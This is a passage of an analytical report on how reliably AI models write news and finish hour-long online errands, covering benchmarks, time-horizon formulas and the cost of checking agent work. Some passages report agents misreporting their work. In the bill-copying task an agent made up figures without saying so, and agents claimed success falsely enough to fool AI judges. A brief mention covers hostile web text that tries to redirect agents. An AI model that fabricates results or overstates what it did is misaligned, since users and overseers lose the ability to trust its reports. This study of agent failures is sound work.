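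Similar weaknesses appear in published journalism. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used detection software and found signs of AI in about 9% of recent newspaper articles. It also found that flagged articles had fewer specific details, vaguer dates and loftier language than older articles by the same reporters. One reporter's older article explained particular ways to buy from Black-owned businesses, while a later one called for "increased and unconditional support". AI may not be the only cause, since the reporter might have had less time for the later story.

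### Whether the facts are right

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large study of how accurately AI assistants answer questions about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

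They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 34%.

The rate of faults also varied with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant faults in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. News articles are more often about events like the earthquake, where the facts are still changing.

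The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with significant faults in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

These figures come from answers to questions, not commissioned articles, where an editor could supply the sources and send back a bad draft. The study didn't compare the answers with journalists' answers, so it can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes. It tested free assistants from mid-2025, and the paid models of late 2026 may do much better.

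Two other tests are closer to writing an article. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes 4,900 AI summaries of scientific papers. Six of the ten models tested systematically overstated the results. The obesity headline at *Science* was an error of this kind. Such errors are easy to miss because the summary describes a real study and every number in it may be correct.

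In the other test, CJR gave four chatbots the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings to summarise. According to Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article*, summaries of around 500 words left out about half the facts and did worse than the human benchmark. They also contained more made-up information than shorter summaries. An editor with the sources at hand can quickly check the facts in a draft, but has to read the whole transcript to find what the draft left out.

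### The quarrel over AI prose

Some heavy users still think that models write badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds it very hard to get good prose from models. When she has them continue scenes from old detective novels, she gets better results by asking a model to predict the next passage than by asking it to write one. Her experience, like the fine-tuning experiment, suggests that models can write better than they usually do. But the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in the same post, calls Google's new Gemini Neon "great at writing".

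*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* makes a more specific complaint about the *Times* quiz. In the passage from Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*, each sentence gives a reason for the one before it. The post argues that none of the seven sentences in Claude's version, which has a similar theme, supports any other. One commenter disagreed and found a deliberate pattern of hidden meanings in Claude's version. If the complaint is right, it matters more for an opinion column than for a novel, because a column is supposed to give readers reasons to agree.

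The usual reply is that most readers don't notice these faults or don't mind them. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read regards it as well established that non-experts are bad at identifying AI text and modestly prefer it. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* adds that most people write badly too, and cites a blind test in which readers rated an AI short story above a human one. In July's *AI #176 Part 1*, Mowshowitz wondered whether he was the weird one for caring. He had also begun to trust Anthropic's Fable model as a fact-checker and copy editor.

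Both sides can be right about their own evidence, but the blind tests don't measure the effect of reading the same style repeatedly, which is part of the complaint. Each reader chooses once between a few passages. Someone who reads twenty articles a week may tire of a style they enjoyed the first time, and a publication that used one model for everything would have this problem even if every article won its comparison.

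### When a model grades the writing

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI model to grade writing instead. This can introduce a bias towards AI text. A model may give high ratings to prose like its own, and models trained on other models' ratings may learn to produce whatever those models rate highly. The bias can also be against AI text, as it was when AI models marked physics essays at Durham University.

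*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by checking its AI judges against experts. Specialists in journalism, policy and intelligence analysis set the standards for news answers and labelled about 2,500 items, and the researchers then measured how well the AI judges agreed with them.

A high rate of agreement doesn't rule out bias, though. Suppose editors compare 100 pairs of human and AI articles and prefer the human one in 60. An AI judge agrees with them on 80 pairs, but in the other 20 it picks the AI article where the editors picked the human one. The judge's choices would then favour AI 60 to 40, the reverse of the editors' result. Researchers therefore need to check whether the disagreements mostly favour one side.

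### Articles that need reporting

None of the studies cited here measured an article that required an interview or a fact that wasn't already online. The closest is *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), in which agents receive incomplete first-hand material gathered by someone else, search for background and write a news story. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) compares an agent's articles with 18 published pieces and supplies the data for each. It can't completely rule out that the model came across the published articles while searching the web.

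Missing information also limited ChatGPT's use at work in 2023. Two weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using it said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. Current agents can search the web and read a company's files, and AMIE's chats with patients suggest that a model could conduct some interviews by text. These studies didn't test whether it would find the right person and ask the right question for a news story.

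Suppose a local newspaper wants 500 words on why the town library now closes on Fridays. The council's minutes give a staff shortage as the reason. A reporter who phones the librarian learns that the staff are available, but the heating has failed and the council has postponed the repair. An AI system working from the minutes could write a clear, well-sourced article with the wrong explanation, and readers who compared the two articles blind might prefer the AI's.

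## Whether agents can finish an hour of online errands

An agent doing an online errand has to change something outside the conversation, so a well-written answer isn't enough. Suppose someone's washing machine leaks and ruins their kitchen floor in the month their home insurance is due for renewal. They ask an agent to file the claim, then find the cheapest policy for next year that covers a £900 bicycle away from home and has an excess of no more than £250. A person might need an hour for this, mostly to fill in forms.

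The agent could misread a page, for example by taking a price that leaves out the bicycle. It could click in the wrong place when a calendar opens over the button it needs. By the time it reaches the third insurer's site, it could forget the £250 limit and accept the £500 excess that the site suggests to make its price look lower. It could fail to notice that the claim form has replaced the date of the leak with today's date. It also has to know when to stop, because the owner wants it to submit the claim but only compare the policies. If the form asks about earlier leaks, the agent should ask the owner instead of guessing.

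### Two-minute tasks

Early agents usually failed at errands much simpler than an hour-long one. In WebArena, a 2023 test that uses copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, people completed 78% of the tasks and the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14%. In OSWorld, an April 2024 test that uses ordinary programs and a browser on a Linux computer, people completed 72.4% and the best agents about 12%. A typical task in either test takes a person about two minutes.

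Agents passed the human score on OSWorld around the end of 2025. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, a system combining GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6% that December. LLM Stats' *OSWorld* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 72.7%. Each beat the human score by about one task. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system overall at 90.2% by August 2026.

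The human score is a modest standard because it comes from college students, who may have been learning some of the programs as they went. The OSWorld team also rewrote most of the task instructions in July 2025, so the students' score was measured on an older version of the test.

Epoch AI reviewed every task in OSWorld and found most of them realistic but simple, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median task needs six actions, and only 5% need more than 50. About 15% need only typed commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. A script is fine for correcting a spreadsheet, but an insurer's website may not offer that shortcut, so OSWorld scores may not carry over to filling in a claim form.

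Epoch also considers about 10% of the tasks seriously faulty. In one, the user says a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The checking program accepts any smaller size, even one too small to use. In another, the user asks to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the program requires noon for both days, though the user never mentioned a time. With this many faults, some passing bad work and others failing good work, we can learn very little from differences between scores near 90%.

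### Errands of an hour and more

The OSWorld team released *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder test, in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and about 70% of them take more than an hour. The tasks use ordinary desktop programs and copies of 31 web services, including email, a bank and a visa application site.

In one task, which resembles the insurance claim, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned company website, following a guide already open on the screen. The receipts are in an email inbox, the matching charges are in a bank account, and the employee's details are in a previous report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can explain, so the test includes a simulated user who answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Claude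 Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost track of the exact daily allowances and attachments.

Agents often failed because they dropped a condition from the instructions, missed a message, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. They seldom failed for lack of basic clicking or coding skills, but they could still misclick when the screen kept changing. In a hotel booking task with a moving pop-up, the agent saw the close button in a screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

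OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. At the end of each task, a program checks about 27 things on average, such as whether the right receipt is attached. Full completion is the share of tasks in which everything is right. Partial credit is the average share of the marks an agent earns on each task, including tasks it doesn't complete. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June results, scored 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit, so it averaged about 43% of the marks on the tasks it didn't complete.

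Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but it can make an agent look more helpful than it is. If an agent filing an expense claim leaves out one receipt and says so, the user can attach it in a minute. But when the agent enters the wrong amount and reports that the claim is finished, the user may not find out until the employer rejects it. Full completion is the more relevant score for someone who wants to hand over the whole errand.

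The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is not directly comparable to Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because OpenAI's figure is for partial credit. According to Steel, which tracks published results, it also covers only an offline subset of the tasks, in a revised version from August. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the same subset, so Astra's lead over a recent competitor was small.

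Astra's partial credit also isn't enough to work out its full-completion score. An agent from the company Simular had 73.0% partial credit but completed 28% of the tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 69.6% and completed 39%. The table adds newer full-completion scores from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and from the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a research partner in the benchmark.

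| Model | Source of the score | Full completion | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | *OSWorld 2.0* | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max (Alibaba) | *Qwen-CUA* | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
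| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Snorkel AI's two entries for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points despite identical settings, and it doesn't explain why, so small differences in this table are weak evidence. The rate of full completion roughly doubled between the June results and Claude Fable 5.1's result in September. Some of that increase comes from repairs to the test. Anthropic used the August tasks with further corrections, and when it reran Claude Opus 5 on this version, the model's partial credit rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. But Fable 5.1 scored 23 points higher than Opus 4.8 on partial credit, so most of the improvement is probably real.

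Using agents for these errands is also getting cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt, which works out to about $56 per completed task.

Most of these tasks take longer than an hour, but the June results suggest that agents don't score much higher on shorter ones than they do overall. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Some tasks are quick for people because they can easily close a moving pop-up or check a video by eye, but both are difficult for agents that work from occasional screenshots.

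### Tests on live websites

Copies of websites make a test repeatable, but they leave out much of what makes real errands difficult. Real sites change their layout, run out of stock and try to block automated visitors. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. The agents did far worse than their published scores on WebVoyager, an earlier live test, had suggested. Many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

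*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested a dozen models on the same tasks. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost about 57 cents per task. Claude Sonnet 4 with a different scaffold scored 40.0% and cost about nine times as much.

Many tests on live websites use an AI model as the judge. It usually looks at the agent's screenshots and final message, and it can mistake a plausible attempt for a success. For example, the last screenshot may show the right hotel while the wrong dates are further up the page, and the agent may report that it followed every instruction. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 25% of the failures, the judge will accept 36 successes and 15 failures, and the published score will be 51%. The error is larger for weaker agents. With the same judge, an agent that completes only 10 tasks would score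 about 32%, more than three times its true rate.

*Back to Basics* (October 2026) removed 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were out of date or because no agent could complete them from the researchers' network. Yet the automatic judge had accepted an agent's work on 17 of the 107. Some of those may have been real successes, if a site let the agent in on that occasion, but the judge probably accepted some failures too.

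Removing the 107 tasks raised the agent's WebVoyager score from 60.3% to 69.2%, so two companies could publish scores nine points apart for the same agent if only one of them removed such tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent scored about 26% with or without the blocked sites. An agent's score on live websites depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of this kind, has 77 everyday tasks such as choosing a product, planning a trip or finding a flat. The tasks have no fixed answer, but a good result has to meet certain conditions. In one task, the agent recommends up to three studio flats. It has to calculate the monthly and moving-in costs correctly, keep them under the limits, and support each rent and date with the landlord's own listing. To pass, a result needs at least 85% of the marks and no seriously incomplete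 part.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 42 of the 77 tasks, or 55%. An AI model judged the results, but when it scored parts of them, it agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other. The 55% is therefore less likely to be inflated than the WebVoyager scores. Even the best agents often made claims that went beyond what the cited web page said. In the flat search, for example, an agent might tell the user that a flat is available in March when the listing only gives a rent.

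Users might do slightly worse than this, because Huang and colleagues repeated any attempt that timed out or crashed until they had a clean run, whereas a user would have to notice the problem and start again. When the researchers graded the same work again after 30 days, its average score had fallen from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the web had changed.

The company Browser Use reports a higher figure in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*. Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites, at about $5.80 each. Browser Use designed the test and supplied the software the model used, so an independent test would be more convincing.

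### Agents that shop and book

Shopping and booking agents can do well on simple pages. *FP-Agent* (2026) had several agents book a flight and shop on pages that the researchers had built. All the agents completed every task, typically within three minutes. Real shops and airlines have more complicated pages, and some don't want automated visitors.

OpenAI has its own test of everyday tasks, such as filling a grocery basket or completing a form. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports an overall score of 80% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. About 100 ChatGPT users wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Sol did better than Astra on LifeVal, which appears to be the same test, at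 about a seventh of the cost. Both the test and the scores come from OpenAI. If the 80% is an average share of the criteria met, it measures partial credit rather than the share of tasks fully completed.

*ClawBench* (2026) comes closer to what a customer would want. Its 153 tasks, on 144 live sites, end in an order, an application or a reservation. The benchmark's software blocks the final request before it reaches the company, so nothing is actually submitted. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops work with agents, cites ClawBench among the live tests in which agents completed far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested.

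According to that study, a live site may also cause a failure by blocking the agent or leaving out a fact it needs, such as the delivery date. In *Back to Basics*, nine of the Online-Mind2Web sites, which accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks, blocked the researchers' agent. The researchers didn't let it try to get past the sites' checks. The customer gets no groceries whatever the cause, but only some of these failures show that the agent lacks ability. A human assistant would usually have been able to use the blocked sites, so a comparison with people has to account for blocked visits.

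These studies show little about payment. ClawBench stops the order, and the shopping task in *FP-Agent* covers searching, filtering, choosing an item and adding it to the basket. Payment can require a bank's security check or a code sent to the owner's phone, and the shop may refuse the card. An agent that handles everything else may still need its owner nearby to complete the payment.

Websites can also mislead an agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research in which manipulative page designs influenced agents more readily than people. An agent might leave an extra warranty in the basket because the shop had already ticked the box. Some pages may contain hostile text meant to give the agent new instructions. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, as its most robust so far on an outside test of such attacks. That is progress, but an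 attack could still succeed against an agent that holds someone's card details.

### How long an errand agents can finish

Results on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 give a rough estimate of the time horizon for errands. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes. In Anthropic's tests, it fully completed 36.1% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the median is about 96 minutes. Fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of about four minutes. If a tenth of the OSWorld tasks are faulty and Fable 5 failed all of those, its success rate on the rest would be about 96%, and the horizons would rise to about 52 and 12 minutes.

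On either assumption, agents like Fable 5 can finish errands of roughly four to twelve minutes four times out of five. They would finish a one-hour errand a little less than half the time. Even the lower figure for the 50% horizon is far longer than the minute or two implied for computer use by METR's 2025 comparison, which showed a 40-to-100-fold gap between fields.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It treats length as the only difference between the tests, but the OSWorld team chose tasks for the second test that contain particular difficulties, such as conflicting records, so an ordinary hour of errands might be easier. On the other hand, neither test includes much of the blocking agents meet on live sites, and the copied websites may allow shortcuts that real ones don't. In about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the pages a user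 would see. Newer models should do somewhat better than Fable 5. However, *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a benchmark from late November still found significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

Researchers could settle the question by recruiting 400 people, each with an errand that should take about an hour and that they would gladly pay someone else to do. They would randomly assign half the errands to an agent and half to freelance assistants. Both would get the same kind of written request, could ask the owner questions, and would work on the real websites with a low-limit payment card. If the agent completed 80% of its 200 errands, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

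The researchers would wait a month before scoring anything. By then the insurer would have accepted or rejected the claim, the parcel would have arrived or failed to arrive, and any unwanted subscription would have shown up on the owner's bank statement.

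## How reliable a system must be, and what checking costs

Whether an AI system can do one-hour tasks depends on how often it has to succeed. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks well over an hour long, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 25 minutes. Some work requires a 99% success rate. The cost of checking the system's work also matters.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

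METR's fitted curve gives one way to convert between success rates. On that curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depend only on the ratio of the 50% horizon h to the task's length t. The horizon needed for given odds is

h = t × 2^(ln(odds)/b)

where b is the slope. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing by a slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, and 2^2.31 is about 5, so 80% success on one-hour tasks needs a 50% horizon of about five hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99. The exponent is then 7.66, and the horizon has to be about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

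A simpler model gives lower figures. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success is (1/2)^(t/h), which rearranges to

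h = t × ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, then to succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks it must succeed at half of tasks about three hours long (0.693/0.223). To succeed at 99% of one-hour tasks, it must succeed at half of tasks about 69 hours long (0.693/0.01005). Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

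In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis in which an AI agent's risk of failure falls as a task continues (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). The analysis uses a Weibull curve, on which the chance of success is (1/2)^((t/h)^k), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. The table shows the 50% horizon that each formula requires for one-hour tasks.

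| Success rate at one hour | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant risk | Falling risk, k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 90% | 12.7 hours | 6.6 hours | 23 hours |
| 99% | 202 hours | 69 hours | 1,160 hours |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve give time horizons that differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and 17 at 99%. A forecast of when AI will do an hour's work with 99% reliability therefore depends mostly on which curve is used. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible, although METR's fits the data slightly better. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

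### What data could decide

The formulas disagree most about very short tasks, so results on those tasks could distinguish between them. On three-minute tasks, a model with a five-hour horizon should fail 0.7% of the time if the risk is constant, 1.8% on METR's curve and 4.3% if the risk falls. Distinguishing the first two would take roughly 600 different three-minute tasks, but METR's whole set has only 228 tasks of all lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because one impossible task in every hundred would add a percentage point to the failure rate. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

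Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per minute is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than others, the safer tasks account for more of the successes at longer lengths. The average risk then seems to fall with length, even though it doesn't fall within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's with a slope of 0.6 fits falling, constant and rising risk equally well.

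Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. With a slope of 0.6, that is 35% of the time for tasks at a model's 50% horizon. If the risk rises within tasks with k = 2, both runs should succeed 43% of the time.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose risk clearly fell. In the older data, the risk seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that tasks of different lengths are equally varied in difficulty. Researchers would need to run agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

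How an agent's risk of failure changes during a task would matter to anyone deciding whether to split up a job. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing an hour's work and the risk is constant, dividing the work into four fresh quarter-hour tasks leaves the chance of finishing all four at 50%. If the risk instead grows in proportion to the time spent on a task (k = 2), the chance rises to 84%.

### The rule against measured pairs

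METR's published pairs of horizons show how well the factor of five holds for particular models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

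For Claude Opus 4.5, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes and Ord's constant-risk assumption predicts 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27 minutes. The rule does better for Claude Mythos Preview, predicting at least three hours and 14 minutes, compared with the four hours Naam gives. Naam's figure would make that model's 50% horizon at least four times as long as its 80% horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so the two Opus models are the exceptions.

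These pairs test the slope of 0.6 but not the shape of METR's curve, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. So they can't show that METR's formula is better than Ord's.

The slopes are sensitive to a few odd results. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so it flattens when a model fails some of them. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Using other reasonable curves changed the model's 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

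Analysts also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, points out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. In his analysis, the best model's 80% horizon was around 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about five minutes for tasks picked at random. The second figure matters more to someone who gives the model whatever tasks come up.

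A METR researcher replied under the post that METR's method is already closer to the second definition. He said METR's figure for the same model, which he thought was Claude Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's are so short because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates, which adds noise. The 80% horizon for a model like Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore probably between five minutes and an hour and a half, and such a model probably could not do an hour's work four times out of five.

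### How strict scoring changes the result

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 130 healthcare and finance tasks. Each task includes a short request, like one a colleague might send, and a folder of files, many of them irrelevant. A typical task is graded on about 50 criteria. The table shows how often the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed under each of three rules.

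| Rule for passing | Healthcare | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Misses at most one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| Meets at least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

The tasks would take a professional an estimated 13.6 hours on average in healthcare and 16.6 in finance, so they don't test one-hour work. If shorter work of the same kind is easier, agents should fail at it no more often than they fail at these tasks. A rough calculation, which assumes that every healthcare task took 13.6 hours and that METR's slope applies, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 50% horizon of about four hours under the strict rule and about 24 hours under the 90% rule. Its predicted success rates on one-hour tasks would be 76% and 94%, respectively. Nobody has measured the slope for this kind of work, so the size of the difference between the rules is more informative than the figures themselves.

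Neither rule is right for every purpose. In one task, someone asks whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out that day. The files show that a share price in South African cents was entered in the accounts as rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. An agent could find this error but say that the reports can go out as soon as someone confirms the currency, before anyone has corrected the price. That answer would fail only one of the 20 criteria, so it would pass at 95% despite its dangerous advice. It would fail under the strict rule, but so would an answer that missed a much less important point. Finley and colleagues don't report professionals' scores under any of the rules, so we don't know how often a competent person would pass.

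Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, collected 480 tasks from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Experts new to the tasks did 96 of them, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. Each task has about four criteria, and an agent has to meet all of them.

In January 2026 the best agent on *APEX-Agents*, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of attempts. It met 39.5% of the criteria on average, so some failed answers were still partly useful. The best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. On DAYJOB, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about a quarter of attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is slightly newer than Gemini 3 Flash, passed none. The *APEX-Agents* task writers could also try their tasks on leading agents and then make the tasks harder, which probably lowered those agents' scores.

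Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each task. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 36.7% of tasks and all eight times on 13.4%. If it had had the same 24% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 89% of them and almost never all eight times. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were similar, with many tasks that it always passed or always failed. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps much less than one would expect from the average success rate, and a person has to do most of the tasks that an agent fails.

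### When checking takes longer than doing

Suppose a person can do a task in an hour, or have an agent do it, check the result and redo the task if the agent has failed. If the check takes c minutes and always finds a failure, the person spends an average of

c + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

where p is the agent's success rate. Delegating saves time whenever p is greater than c/60. The table compares a task that takes five minutes to check with one that takes 45. The last row is for someone who never checks, if each failure later costs 20 hours of work to put right.

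| | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-minute check | 35 min | 17 min | 6 min |
| 45-minute check | 75 min | 57 min | 46 min |
| No check | 600 min | 240 min | 12 min |

An agent that fails half the time saves 25 minutes on the first kind of task, such as repairing software that has good automatic tests. On the second kind, the same agent wastes 15 minutes, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves only three. Many legal research notes are of the second kind, because a partner has to read the judgments and may have to repeat the search to find out what is missing.

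For the second kind of task, better reliability helps most when it lets people stop checking. With these numbers, a 45-minute check is worth doing only if the agent fails more than about 4% of the time. At 99% success, dropping the check cuts the average time spent per task from 46 minutes to 12. But if a failure takes up 1,000 hours instead of 20, perhaps because a client sues, the check is worth doing unless the failure rate is below about 0.08%. No single required success rate, such as 80% or 99%, therefore suits all professional work.

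The formula is too favorable to agents in one respect, because real checks miss some errors. On the fund reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems and rightly advised holding the reports, but it missed the $26 million position and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them. Someone who read only its memo would probably have trusted it. To catch the error, they would have needed to compare the prices with screenshots attached to an email, which is a large part of the original job.

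The formula can also be too harsh on AI systems, because a person can often repair a failed attempt in less than an hour, and many employers check people's work too. If a partner would spend 20 minutes reading a trainee's note anyway, only the extra time spent on an AI system's note counts against the system. That extra time may be substantial, because the partner knows what mistakes trainees usually make and which trainees to trust.

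### Seven minutes instead of an hour

In a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page, to 48 freelancers and four agents. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which would turn an hour into seven minutes. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the researchers estimated computing costs of $0.94 and $2.39 for two of the agents.

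The time saving excludes the tasks the agents failed, and their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. It also excludes the time people spend checking the agents' work. A person can do something else while an agent works for seven minutes, but a 45-minute check occupies them throughout, however long the agent took.

Checking an agent's work can take nearly as long as doing the task. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. The user couldn't tell this from the spreadsheet alone and would have to compare every figure with the bills.

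The freelancers could use AI tools too, and about a quarter of their recorded work involved them. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and correcting its work. In the formula, a 50% success rate and a 41-minute check could produce a slowdown of that size. But the evidence for this slowdown is thin. Only a quarter of the freelancers who used AI, about three people, gave it the whole task, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such people may also have been less skilled. The agents date from 2025, and better ones would leave less to correct.

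People can also avoid some failures by doing the step an agent is worst at. In one data-analysis task, the agent Manus got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and together they finished 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

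## Which people are the yardstick

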